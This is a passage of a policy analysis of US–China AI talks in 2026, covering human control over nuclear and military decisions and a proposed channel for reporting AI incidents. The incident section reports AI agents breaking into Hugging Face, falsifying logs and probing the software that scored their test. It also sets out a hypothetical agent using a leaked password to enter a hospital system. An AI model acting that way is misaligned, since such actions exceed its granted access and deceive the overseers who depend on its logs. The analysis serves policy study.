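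Bessent said the United States had begun work on the dialogue "at President Trump's direction", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries and said their interests would not always coincide. He described the task as reconciling competition with "the responsibilities of leadership". On trade, he repeated that the American aim was to "de-risk, not to decouple".

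China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), he called for wider cooperation in trade, science and technology, and quoted the saying that the future is bright but the road has twists and turns. Bessent described a narrow programme for managing risk, while Xie treated technology as part of a general improvement in relations. American and Chinese officials had differed in much the same way at Woodside.

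### The November round

Chinese commentary in October set out a more demanding agenda than Bessent's. Yuyuan Tantian expected the November round to cover three subjects. Officials would first discuss how to classify and grade AI risks, including what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours amount to a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents governments should report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if a government failed to report one. Finally, they would place AI within broader exchanges in which China participated fully and more countries had a voice.

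The first two subjects overlap with what Triolo and Bessent had described, but consequences for failing to report would make the incident channel more like a binding agreement. Yuyuan Tantian did not present this as an official Chinese proposal, and it may only be an opening position or the view of the people it interviewed. One of them, California state senator Jerry McNerney, suggested that his state could build trust with China while the federal government moved more slowly.

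The Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November as the date and were preparing the round within the trade consultations. It said their teams had met several times, online and in person, to settle the agenda and participants. However, UDN gave no source for the date. It also said the governments had promised in September to hold another round in the fourth quarter, although both had in fact named November. The report is plausible, but it does not establish that the date was official.

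News searches in English and Chinese on 4 December 2026 found no report that the round had taken place, so it remains uncertain whether the two sides met.

Officials may have met about AI without announcing it, but another group under the same economic track did publicise its meeting. The US–China working group on agriculture first met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and the Commerce Ministry released an account the next day, according to the Argentine newspaper Ámbito (2026). That meeting produced no specific agreement, so a lack of results would not by itself explain silence about AI. Security is a better reason for discretion, although both governments publicised the Geneva talks.

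The governments might instead count the Shenzhen summit of 19 November as their November exchange. Bessent had said that the summit would advance the dialogue, and he reported afterwards that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. But a conversation between presidents is a poor substitute for a working session on testing methods and reporting rules. In an opinion article for the Chinese business outlet Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri proposed that the dialogue next take up developers' duties before they release a system. The caption above his article still gave November as the date of the next dialogue, though it may have repeated the September announcement.

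A postponement seems the most likely of these explanations. The talks had already been delayed once, from early summer to September, and the new American limits on remote access to chips came out only eleven days before the date UDN reported. Trump and Xi's December meeting in Miami also gives officials a convenient new deadline. However, a late announcement could still show that the round went ahead on time.

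### What changes when finance and trade officials lead

The new dialogue differs from the Geneva talks most clearly in who runs it.

| | Geneva, May 2024 | New York, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American lead | Officials from the National Security Council and State Department | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |
| Chinese lead | A Foreign Ministry director-general | Vice Premier He Lifeng |
| Setting | A separate meeting on AI | One part of a round of trade consultations |
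| Participants made public | The agencies on both sides | The two leads |
| Next meeting | No date | November |

The clearest improvement over the Geneva talks is the negotiators' rank. Bessent and He deal directly with their presidents, and Bessent accompanied Trump to Shenzhen. When the two negotiators agreed on an incident channel in New York, Trump and Xi could approve it within the week. The mid-level officials in Geneva could do little more than report back to their superiors.

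The trade consultations also give the two governments regular occasions to discuss AI. He Lifeng and Bessent were already holding rounds of talks and video calls for other reasons, so neither government needs to arrange a special meeting to raise the subject. The Geneva channel had no such routine. A finance ministry also has some interest of its own in AI risk because, according to Quartz, the dangers that worry both sides include attacks on financial systems.

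The obvious weakness of a channel led by Bessent and He is expertise. The Asia Society had criticised the Geneva channel for relying on generalists, and treasury and trade delegations don't normally test AI models or decide how armed forces use them. Bessent and He could bring in people who do. China reportedly wanted technical talks, and it spent a month consulting on which ministries to send. Both suggest that Beijing had specialists in mind. But neither government has publicly named any, so outsiders cannot judge whether the new delegations know more than the old ones.

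AI also has to compete with everything else on the trade agenda. When He, Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer spoke by video on 6 November, the Chinese summary carried by CCTV expressed China's serious concern about recent American trade restrictions but did not mention AI, even though the next round was due that month. The summary is only a few sentences long, so the officials may well have discussed AI. Still, tariffs and farm purchases give leaders numbers to announce. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, said that agricultural trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might prefer to begin with something easy.

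The greatest risk is linkage, in which progress on one subject depends on concessions on another. In Geneva the Americans could answer complaints about export controls by saying the meeting was about safety. Bessent cannot separate the subjects so easily. In his CNBC interview after Shenzhen, which UDN reported from Reuters, he announced the understanding on military AI and defended the limits on chips. He said American laboratories' technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He insisted that competition would not affect the military understanding, but any Chinese official who heard the interview had reason to wonder whether the safety talks and the chip limits were part of the same policy.

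Linking AI safety to trade could also help. China wanted relief from export controls in 2024, and a forum that handles trade can at least discuss what Washington might offer in return for safety commitments. But Bessent publicly described the chip restrictions as appropriate and gave no sign that he would ease them in return for anything. The Commerce Department, not Bessent, issues the rules, and he had to play down a difference with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over how far they should go.

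The dialogue now depends partly on overall trade relations. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If it lapses and the consultations stop, the AI talks will lose their meeting place, even if neither government objects to the talks themselves.

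## Human control over nuclear weapons and other military decisions

Human control means that a person, not an AI system, makes a given decision. Its requirements depend on the decision and the time available. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and both governments published matching wording. Bessent says that Trump and Xi did the same for other military decisions in Shenzhen two years later, but the evidence for that understanding is his spoken account.

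### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese Foreign Ministry's English text words this the same way, except that it says the presidents stressed the need rather than affirmed it. The newsletter Pekingnology reprints both texts in *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*.

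The surrounding sentences differ more. In the American text, the leaders also affirm the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety, while the Chinese text mentions only international cooperation and "AI for good and for all". The White House adds that both leaders stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", which the Chinese text omits. Beijing thus publicly accepted human control over nuclear use but did not publish a general caution about military AI.

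Neither version of the nuclear sentence mentions AI, but both governments put it in a passage about AI, and Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) treats it as a statement about AI. The commitment is also weak, because the governments only affirmed or stressed a need, and neither promised to change its forces or disclose how they work.

Sullivan explained the statement to reporters the same day, in the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). He said it was the first time the two countries had said this together. Asked how imminent the threat was, he said he did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He was more worried about the long-term danger if two major nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on "basically anything" in either field. He said a simple principle was a good place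 to start.

Sullivan also called the Lima statement nuclear risk reduction, meaning practices that help countries avoid mistakes and miscalculation. He distinguished this from arms control, which deals with how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them. He did not predict any further steps, and he had no assurance that Trump's team would carry the agreement forward.

### How far each government had moved

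The United States already had a broader policy. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, urged China and Russia to do the same.

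China had made no equivalent nuclear pledge. It has said since its first nuclear test in 1964 that it would never use nuclear weapons first. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI always to remain under human control, but the initiative covers AI in general and does not address nuclear command.

A reporter in Lima reminded Sullivan that China had recently refused to sign a text in Seoul about AI and nuclear launches, and asked whether Beijing's position had changed. Sullivan said he couldn't speak for Chinese decision-making, but that the two sides had an agreement that day that they did not have at Woodside, according to the White House.

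China may have accepted the Lima statement in November because it was narrower than the Seoul text, which China had declined in September 2024. The Seoul text, from a summit on military AI, called for human control over all actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions, much like the American policy. The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so China could have agreed to it without changing its position on the rest. But the Seoul text was long and covered many other military uses of AI, so China may have had other reasons to decline it.

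### Which stages of a nuclear decision the words cover

The use of nuclear weapons depends on work that many people and machines do before and after the decision to use them. The table divides this work into six stages and gives the plainest reading of the Lima wording for each.

| Stage | What happens | What AI could do | Does the Lima statement cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Satellites and radars look for missile launches | Classify signals as an attack or a false alarm | No |
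| Intelligence analysis | Analysts judge what an adversary is doing and why | Sort reports and estimate intentions | No |
| Option generation | Planners prepare possible responses | Propose, rank or remove options | No |
| Decision | A leader decides whether to use nuclear weapons | Make the choice | Yes |
| Communications | Commanders send the order and forces confirm that it is genuine | Route or authenticate messages | Not expressly |
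| Execution | Crews launch the weapons | Carry out the launch sequence | Not expressly |

The 2022 American policy covers more, because "informing" includes warning, analysis and options, and "executing" includes communications and launch. But its promise applies only to "critical" actions, which the policy does not list.

The Lima statement could be read more broadly, as also requiring people to check the warning and the options. Both governments wrote of control *over* the decision, and a leader who sees only what an AI system has selected arguably has little control. This reading is reasonable, but neither readout explicitly supports it, and China had just declined a text that would have stated the requirement.

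The two governments also had practical reasons not to restrict AI in the earlier stages. AI that filters out false alarms or processes satellite data faster could give a leader more time to think. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, said in October 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. A ban on AI in all six stages would have prevented the use he wanted.

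### Three difficult cases

An AI warning system could report an attack that is not happening. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system, which did not use modern AI, mistakenly reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm because five missiles seemed too few for a real first strike and ground radars had not confirmed the launch.

The Lima statement requires a human only for the final decision on how to respond, so an AI system could make the same mistake without violating it. Petrov could compare a specific claim with other evidence. If an AI system combined the satellite and radar data into one confident assessment, an officer might have no independent evidence to check it against. The American policy of 2022 would at least require a human at the warning stage, because the warning informs the president's decision.

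Suppose an AI system recommends one option when a leader has four minutes left to decide, and the leader accepts it. This satisfies the literal wording of the Lima statement because a person made the decision. But while four minutes is enough time to refuse the recommendation, it is too little to examine it. The leader may not know which options the system discarded, or whether a different assumption would have changed its recommendation.

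Control in this case depends mostly on choices that governments make long before a crisis. They could require the system to present several options, always including waiting, and to show the evidence each one depends on. They could also build forces that survive an attack, so that the leader doesn't have to decide in four minutes. China's no-first-use policy in principle gives its leaders that time, because they can wait until an attack has landed. But the Pentagon has reported that China is developing the ability to launch after it detects incoming missiles and before they hit. That would put Chinese leaders under the same time pressure as American ones.

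Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council complained that the field lacks concrete scenarios of this kind and told VOA that "we should do this homework before paying a terrible price". The Lima statement includes no minimum time, no required alternatives and no test of whether a leader understood the advice.

**A pre-authorised system retaliates after the leaders are killed.** The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this situation. According to most accounts, leaders could activate it in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command, it would pass launch authority to a small crew in a bunker. In those accounts, people make the final decision, so such a system would be compatible with the Lima statement, which does not specify which human must be in control.

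A fully automatic version is harder to judge, but it seems incompatible with the statement, whose word "maintain" suggests control that lasts until the weapons are used. A leader would have approved a rule, perhaps months earlier, and the machine would determine whether the facts matched it. If the sensors were wrong, nobody could stop the launch. A government that wanted such a system could still argue that the leader had made the decision in advance and the machine was only carrying it out.

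In this case, a government would also be most tempted to break its word. A country that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack may want its adversary to believe that retaliation is certain. An automatic system makes that threat more credible. The country with the smaller arsenal has more reason to worry about a surprise attack.

### The Shenzhen understanding

Bessent described a wider understanding on 20 November 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. In his interview with CNBC, as AsiaOne reported it, he used three different formulas:

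- humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The three wordings differ in scope. The first applies to every military decision, including a drone's choice of a single target. The other two apply only to major actions or operations, and the last one only to their launch. All three are weaker than the Lima statement in one respect, because they require humans to be involved in a decision rather than to control it. A technician who switches on a system, for example, is involved in what it does next but may not control it. Bessent was speaking in a television interview, so his exact words may not mean much, but there is no official text to check them against.

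In Xinhua's account of the meeting, Xi's call for human control is broader than Bessent's version because it covers civilian AI, but less specific because it does not mention military decisions. Xi presented it as something the two countries should work on together, not something they had settled.

Xi's phrase was also not new. It had appeared in China's governance initiative of 2023 and in the headline of the Business Times' report on his visit to the White House on 24 September, *‘Under human control’* (2026). Xi would probably have used it in Shenzhen whether or not he had agreed to anything about the armed forces, so his remarks are consistent with Bessent's account but do not confirm it.

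Two remarks by Trump support the claim that he and Xi discussed limits on AI, but neither mentions the rule Bessent described. Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR. He gave no details and spoke of the guardrails as still to come. He had also told Fox News that both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint.

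In Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), from the same day, Trump, Xi and Putin reaffirm that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The text does not mention AI, though it would have been a natural place to repeat the Lima statement and add Russia to it. The declaration has only four short points and had to satisfy three governments, so the omission is weak evidence about what Trump and Xi agreed between themselves. Still, the only joint text from the summit added no support for either Lima or Shenzhen.

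Bessent had travelled to Shenzhen with Trump, so he was well placed to know what the presidents said. He also had an interest in presenting the trip as a success, and he counted this agreement among its major achievements. Most likely, the presidents discussed the principle and did not disagree, and Bessent then described this more precisely than they had. AsiaOne also reports that the agreement required "other safeguards", but does not name any.

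### What "major military actions" could include

Udinmwen's headline refers to "major military strikes", which is narrower than Bessent's "actions" and "operations". A nuclear launch, an invasion, or a large missile attack on another country's bases is a major action on any definition. Most existing military uses of automation are harder to classify.

- **Defensive guns on ships.** American and Chinese warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a crew may have only seconds to react. A rule that covered them would leave the ships exposed, so neither navy is likely to accept it.
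- **Drone swarms.** A commander orders the launch and the drones then choose their own targets. A human has launched the operation, as Bessent's last formula requires, but no human has chosen whom to kill.
- **Cyber operations.** An AI agent that disables a power grid might do more damage than an air strike without anyone firing a weapon. An agent might also go beyond the target its operators gave it.
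- **A single shot at the wrong moment.** An unmanned vessel that sinks a patrol boat near Taiwan has carried out a small action with possibly enormous consequences.

The last example shows why size is a poor test. A better definition would depend on how likely an action is to start or widen a war. But commanders would find this hard to apply in advance, and the two governments would disagree, especially about the waters around Taiwan.

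Existing policies do not fill the gap. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, updated in January 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not require a person to approve each target. In 2018, China proposed at the United Nations a definition of lethal autonomous weapons so narrow that it would cover only systems that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started. Both governments could keep these policies and still claim to follow Bessent's understanding, which may explain why the presidents found it easy to agree.

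### How both governments acted on wider texts

The two governments have mostly avoided joining the same multilateral rules on military AI. They came closest in The Hague in February 2023, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that the Netherlands and South Korea started. Both endorsed the summit's call to action, a general, non-binding appeal for responsible use.

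At the same summit, the United States published its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary practices such as testing systems, training the people who use them and keeping senior officials responsible for the most consequential applications. More than fifty countries have joined, but China has not. The February version included a broad sentence on human control over nuclear weapons, covering both informing and executing decisions. The United States removed that sentence from the final version of November 2023, although it asked other countries in speeches to make the same pledge.

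The two governments split again at the second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024. The United States endorsed the final text, including its sentence on nuclear weapons, and China did not. Neither endorsed the closing document at the third summit, in Spain in February 2026. American policy had changed by then, as the Trump administration was generally suspicious of international rules on AI.

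In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. It called for human control over these systems. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, while China appears to have abstained. Opposing the resolution did not amount to supporting machine control, and Britain and France had made their own pledges to keep humans in charge. But the resolution covered whole command systems, not just the final decision, and the countries that own those systems did not want the General Assembly to set conditions for them.

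China has thus agreed to more on nuclear weapons and AI with the United States alone than in any wider group, while the United States endorsed broader language in Seoul than in Lima. In Lima the two governments had to agree on only one sentence, and no other countries were adding demands about disarmament or conventional weapons. But that sentence leaves out most of what the longer texts were meant to cover.

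### What outsiders can check

Anyone can check some of this record by comparing the two Lima readouts, seeing which countries endorsed a declaration and looking up a UN vote. A Chinese text or a joint statement from the next summit that repeated Bessent's words would show that Beijing accepts them.

Compliance is much harder to observe. Analysts can count missile silos in satellite images, but they cannot see what software a warning centre uses or whether a leader has approved automatic retaliation. Inspectors who examined the software would learn about a country's weak points, and engineers could change it after they left. The code also would not show how much an officer trusts its output. People's exact role depends on training, habits and the time available, and some of it would become visible only in a crisis.

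The Lima statement still has some value. National leaders rarely want to give up the power to decide on nuclear war, so the promise mostly matches what both governments already want to do, and it needs less checking than a promise to give up something useful. Within each government, an officer or official who opposes an automated system can also cite the president's own words, and someone who wants to build one has to explain why those words do not apply.

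The main objection is that the promise prevents very little because neither government is currently tempted to break it. Sullivan himself saw no imminent risk. Automation may become more attractive as missiles get faster and AI improves, and each government would then have to rely on the other's word when it had most reason to doubt it. A government that wrongly trusted the promise might neglect precautions such as separate warning systems that do not share the same software.

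Sullivan answered that the statement would be a foundation for further work. This is fair, but it makes the value of the Lima statement depend on what follows. For example, officials could tell each other which stages they believe the sentence covers, without revealing any software. Two years later, the leaders had agreed to a dialogue on nuclear risks that does not mention AI, and to the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, which China has not published. The Lima statement is still useful as the only sentence on the subject that both governments have put in writing. The Shenzhen understanding cannot yet serve the same purpose, because a Chinese officer who objected to an autonomous weapon would have no Chinese text to cite.

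## A channel for reporting AI incidents

An incident channel is an agreed line through which one government tells the other about a serious AI failure or attack. In September 2026 the United States and China both stated in writing that they would set one up, though each government wrote only one sentence about it. These written statements still give the channel a firmer basis than the Shenzhen understanding on military AI.

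### What the two governments agreed and what they left open

The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) traces the idea of a channel for AI emergencies to Woodside, where Xi and his foreign minister seemed convinced that the two countries needed one. When American officials returned to the idea in May 2026, one told reporters that the channel's form was "yet to be determined".

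In New York on 20 September, Bessent proposed to He Lifeng what he called a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the talks left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal. Six days later, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported an agreement on a channel for "AI-related incidents". The White House used almost the same wording, and neither text limits the channel to national security. Bessent later spoke of alerts about serious incidents, but nobody has published criteria for what counts as serious.

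Neither text defines an incident or specifies what each side must disclose. The White House did not name the agencies that would run the channel or explain how it would work, according to Arab48 (2026), an Arabic-language news site. InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology site, found no start date.

The agreement may have been looser than the announcements implied. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reported that Bessent told an interviewer a week after the summit that he planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree to it. He may have meant the detailed procedures, but it is odd to talk of proposing something both governments had already accepted.

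In September, the countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). An AI agent that entered a military network could fall under both arrangements, so officials would need to know in advance which line to use. The same month, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). A line that only carries messages between the two governments should satisfy him, but a joint body that investigated incidents and assigned blame probably would not.

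### What counts as an incident

A workable definition of an AI incident might be an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm in the other country, or does something the other government could mistake for an attack. This covers four different kinds of event.

| Kind of event | Who intended it | Example | What the channel could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Nobody; the system did its assigned job badly | A tool that manages network traffic cuts off a port's computers | Explain the fault and help with repairs |
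| Unauthorised agent behaviour | No person; the agent took steps its operator had not permitted | Agents leave a test environment and enter another company's servers | Report that nobody ordered it, and confirm that the agent has stopped |
| Criminal misuse | A private person or group | A gang uses a model to lock a hospital's files for ransom | Pass on leads and deny government involvement |
| State attack | A government | A military unit uses an agent to disable a power grid | Carry a protest or a demand for an explanation |

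Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution uses only two categories, according to VOA: accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks that use AI. This is simpler, but it groups attacks by criminal gangs with attacks by armies, and a government should respond to them very differently.

No government will use the channel to report its own attack. The channel is mainly useful for the other three kinds of event, because the victim cannot at first tell them apart from an attack. For example, a hospital that loses its records will not immediately know whether the cause was a bug, an AI agent, a criminal gang or a foreign army.

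Some real events don't fit neatly into any of the rows. In the interview that Brown reported, Bessent mentioned a case in which Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. The model and the victim were both Chinese, and only the recipient was American. If an American company noticed such a leak first, Washington would be telling Beijing about a Chinese failure. Such a report would be useful, but a definition limited to harm that one country's AI does to the other would exclude it.

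The governments may also disagree about what counts as harm. China's spy chief warned in September that AI could fuel "cognitive" warfare against the government, Brown reports. If Beijing wanted the channel to cover AI-generated political content, Washington would almost certainly refuse, since much of that content is lawful speech in the United States. The two governments could more easily agree to cover damage to computers and physical systems.

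### A worked example: an agent in a Chinese hospital

Suppose an American company asks one of its AI agents to collect data on stroke treatment. The agent finds a leaked password online and uses it to log in to a Chengdu hospital's records system. It copies so many files that the server fails, and the emergency department has to turn ambulances away.

The hospital detects the problem first, because its screens freeze. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious network incidents within an hour, and other network operators within four. The Chinese government could know about the intrusion the same morning. The company may notice nothing for days, because the agent appears to be doing its job.

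Once its engineers find the intrusion in the agent's logs, the company has to decide whom to tell. California requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the law counts a loss of control as such an incident only if it kills or injures someone. If the ambulances reach another hospital in time, the company may have no duty under the law to report anything. Even a report to California would not necessarily reach the federal officials who staff the line to Beijing. A company that fears lawsuits and sanctions also has good reason to wait until it is certain.

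The next step is attribution. The company must establish that its own agent did this, and not a customer's agent or someone using a stolen account. If it can get the hospital's records, it can compare the times and internet addresses in them with the agent's logs. Washington must then establish that no American agency directed the agent, which requires asking the intelligence services whether they were working in the same network. Intelligence services dislike such questions, and the person who staffs the AI line may not have clearance to hear the answer. But if Washington sends an assurance without asking, it could be false, and Beijing would then have little reason to believe the next one.

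Somebody then has to decide whether to notify. The case for waiting is that the facts are incomplete and the admission is embarrassing. The case for speed is that Chinese investigators are already looking for a culprit and have found an American address. A short, incomplete message sent early is probably worth more than a full report a week later, provided that it is clear about what is still unknown. It might contain:

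- the time of the intrusion and the system the agent entered;
- the internet addresses it used, so that hospital staff can find and block any remaining connections;
- the task the company had given it, and whether any person chose the hospital;
- whether the company has stopped the agent, and what it has done with the copied files;
- what the American side does not yet know;
- a technical contact who can answer questions immediately.

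None of this requires the company to hand over its model or explain how it works.

Beijing must then decide whether to believe the message. A spy service caught in a hospital network would also want to blame a runaway agent, so the statement alone proves little. Some evidence is harder to fake. The company's account is more credible if the notice arrives before China has complained and its technical details match hospital records that the Americans have not seen. It is more credible still if the same agent entered American or European hospitals that week, or if the files it took have no intelligence value. Giving up every address and password also supports the account, because a real spy would lose access to the network by doing so.

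None of this is conclusive. A careful intelligence service could sacrifice one operation to protect another, or use an agent that enters many hospitals' systems as cover for the one it is targeting. But the notice gives Beijing claims it can check and a reason to delay retaliation while it checks them.

### How fast notice could have come in 2026

The Hugging Face break-in gives a real timetable. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), which OpenAI published that August, and press coverage of it, events ran as follows:

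- 11–13 July: the agents attack Hugging Face.
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the attack.
- 20 July: OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them.

If the victim had been a Chinese company, Washington could not have sent an accurate notice before 20 July, nine days after the attack began and four days after the victim made it public. A hotline would not have shortened the delay, because the company did not yet know. If asked about the attack during those nine days, an American official would have said that the United States knew nothing of it, and that answer would not have shown whether the official was being honest.

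A working channel could make such a delay more dangerous. If Beijing expected a notice within hours of any accident, it might take silence as a sign that the attack was deliberate. The two governments would have to agree not to interpret a missing notice that way, at least in the first days.

It would also help if officials could use the line to ask questions as well as send alerts. A Chinese official could have called on 16 July, passed on the attackers' addresses and asked whether an American company recognised them. Washington could then have sent the addresses to the few companies that run agents on this scale, and OpenAI might have found the cause before 20 July. The September announcements do not rule this out, but Bessent has described the channel only as a way to send alerts.

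Two other details of the case bear on the cover-story problem. The agents falsified logs, so a company could pass on its records in good faith and still mislead both governments. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, also concluded in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the software scoring their test worked. A Chinese security official told that 700 agents had broken into a company's servers for this reason might well have thought it a poor excuse.

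Outside help can arrive without an official channel. Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the agents. Xiao, who is deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that runs the unofficial security dialogue, sees this as evidence for international cooperation. This evidence is limited, because anyone can download an open model without consulting its makers.

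The breach of the Australian health portal is less useful for judging speed, because VOA reports that Australia announced it but does not give the date of the breach or of any warning from OpenAI. But Australia is a US ally and had little reason to suspect an American attack. China would have had more reason, and a similar breach there could have caused a crisis.

### Earlier hotlines and notice agreements

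The best-known precedent is the direct link between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, urgent letters between the two leaders took hours to send, decode and translate. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a teleprinter line. It carried text instead of speech to give leaders time to think and to reduce translation mistakes. Operators sent test messages every hour.

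One early use of the link involved an incident like those the AI channel is meant for. In June 1967, during the Arab–Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, apparently by mistake. President Lyndon Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship and why, because Soviet leaders could otherwise have thought the United States was entering the war. Johnson knew where his aircraft were going, though, whereas an AI company may not know what its agents are doing.

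The accidents agreement of 30 September 1971 added rules about when to use such a link. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. They also promised to report unidentified objects on their missile warning systems, and interference with those systems, if these carried the same risk. This is probably the best model for a rule on when to report AI incidents, because governments did not have to know the cause of an incident before reporting it. However, the agreement was narrow, and unauthorised acts by AI agents may be common and hard to detect, unlike nuclear detonations.

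The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 is a closer parallel for frequent, smaller AI incidents. American and Soviet warships often shadowed each other in the 1960s and sometimes collided. The agreement prohibited simulated attacks on the other side's ships, set up common signals, and had naval attachés exchange information after collisions and other incidents. Officers from the two navies also met every year to review recent cases. Dangerous encounters became less common, though both navies already wanted fewer of them. The yearly review may be the most useful part to copy for AI, because engineers who had worked through a dozen minor cases together would find a serious one easier to judge.

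The United States and China have both joined a convention on reporting nuclear accidents, which governments adopted in September 1986 in response to Chernobyl. The reactor had exploded on 26 April, but the Soviet Union said nothing in public until the 28th, when a Swedish nuclear plant had already detected the fallout. The convention obliges a state to report an accident if the radiation could seriously affect another country. The report must include the time, the place where appropriate, and the assumed cause. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is optional. An AI agreement could also make reporting optional for military systems, although their failures are the most likely to look like attacks.

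The record of crisis communication between the US and China is less encouraging. When a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan in April 2001, Joseph Prueher, the American ambassador, spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials, who did not answer. The two militaries agreed to set up a telephone link in 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but China declined. Its defence ministry said the United States had used force against a civilian airship and had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

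Unanswered calls have two common explanations, which need different remedies. One is that Chinese officials may be unable to speak until their leaders have settled on a position, which takes time in a crisis. The governments could authorise duty officers in advance to acknowledge messages and exchange technical facts, and could test the line daily so that leaving calls unanswered never became routine. The other explanation is that Beijing refuses calls on purpose, which better procedures would not change. Some Chinese analysts think crisis lines make it safer for the United States to send ships and aircraft close to China, and refusing a call also shows anger. Deliberate refusal may matter less for AI accidents, since a country whose hospital has just lost its records gains little by refusing to hear how to restore them.

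The cybercrime hotline that Barack Obama and Xi agreed on in 2015 is closer in subject. It was meant to handle disputes over requests to investigate attacks, but the ministerial talks that oversaw it lapsed after 2017. The AI channel has a similar weakness because its details depend on a dialogue that either side can suspend.

### Thresholds and contact points

Experts disagree about how serious an event must be before a government reports it. Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm. In the Chengdu example, the incident would meet Triolo's threshold as soon as the agent logs in, but would meet Chan's only when the emergency department closes.

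A rule that required notice of any unauthorised access could produce so many notices that the recipients stop reading them, because AI agents already attempt a great deal online. A rule that required notice only of harm would keep the number low, but notices would arrive only after the damage was done. Two thresholds would probably work best. Technical staff could exchange routine notices about unauthorised access, and officials with authority to speak for their governments would take over when an event had caused serious harm or looked like an attack. Sisson suggests a further level for incidents that affect nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, where word should quickly reach both leaders.

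Xiao's longer list of subjects includes major safety incidents, unexpected behaviour by frontier models, significant cyber events involving AI, large failures in critical infrastructure, and newly found weaknesses in AI systems. Unexpected model behaviour is the most ambitious item, because it could cover an event entirely inside one company's laboratory that harmed nobody. Reports of such behaviour would give the other country the earliest warning, but governments have little reason to volunteer them.

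Whatever the threshold, Triolo thinks each government first needs a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents. The American side is weakest on this point, and the US government cannot pass on incidents that companies have not reported to it. According to Brown, Bessent said in the same interview that the government's reviews of new models are voluntary, though the administration reserves the right to intervene, and that people at the laboratories have to accept responsibility.

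The other practical question is who would staff the channel. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies, universities and safety groups know most about frontier models but governments manage crises. She proposes starting with designated emergency contact points in the relevant agencies and later developing them into a more formal mechanism. Triolo proposes dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. The proposals are compatible and would both be cheap, but neither would work unless the contact can quickly reach an engineer at the company and an official who is allowed to speak to the other government.

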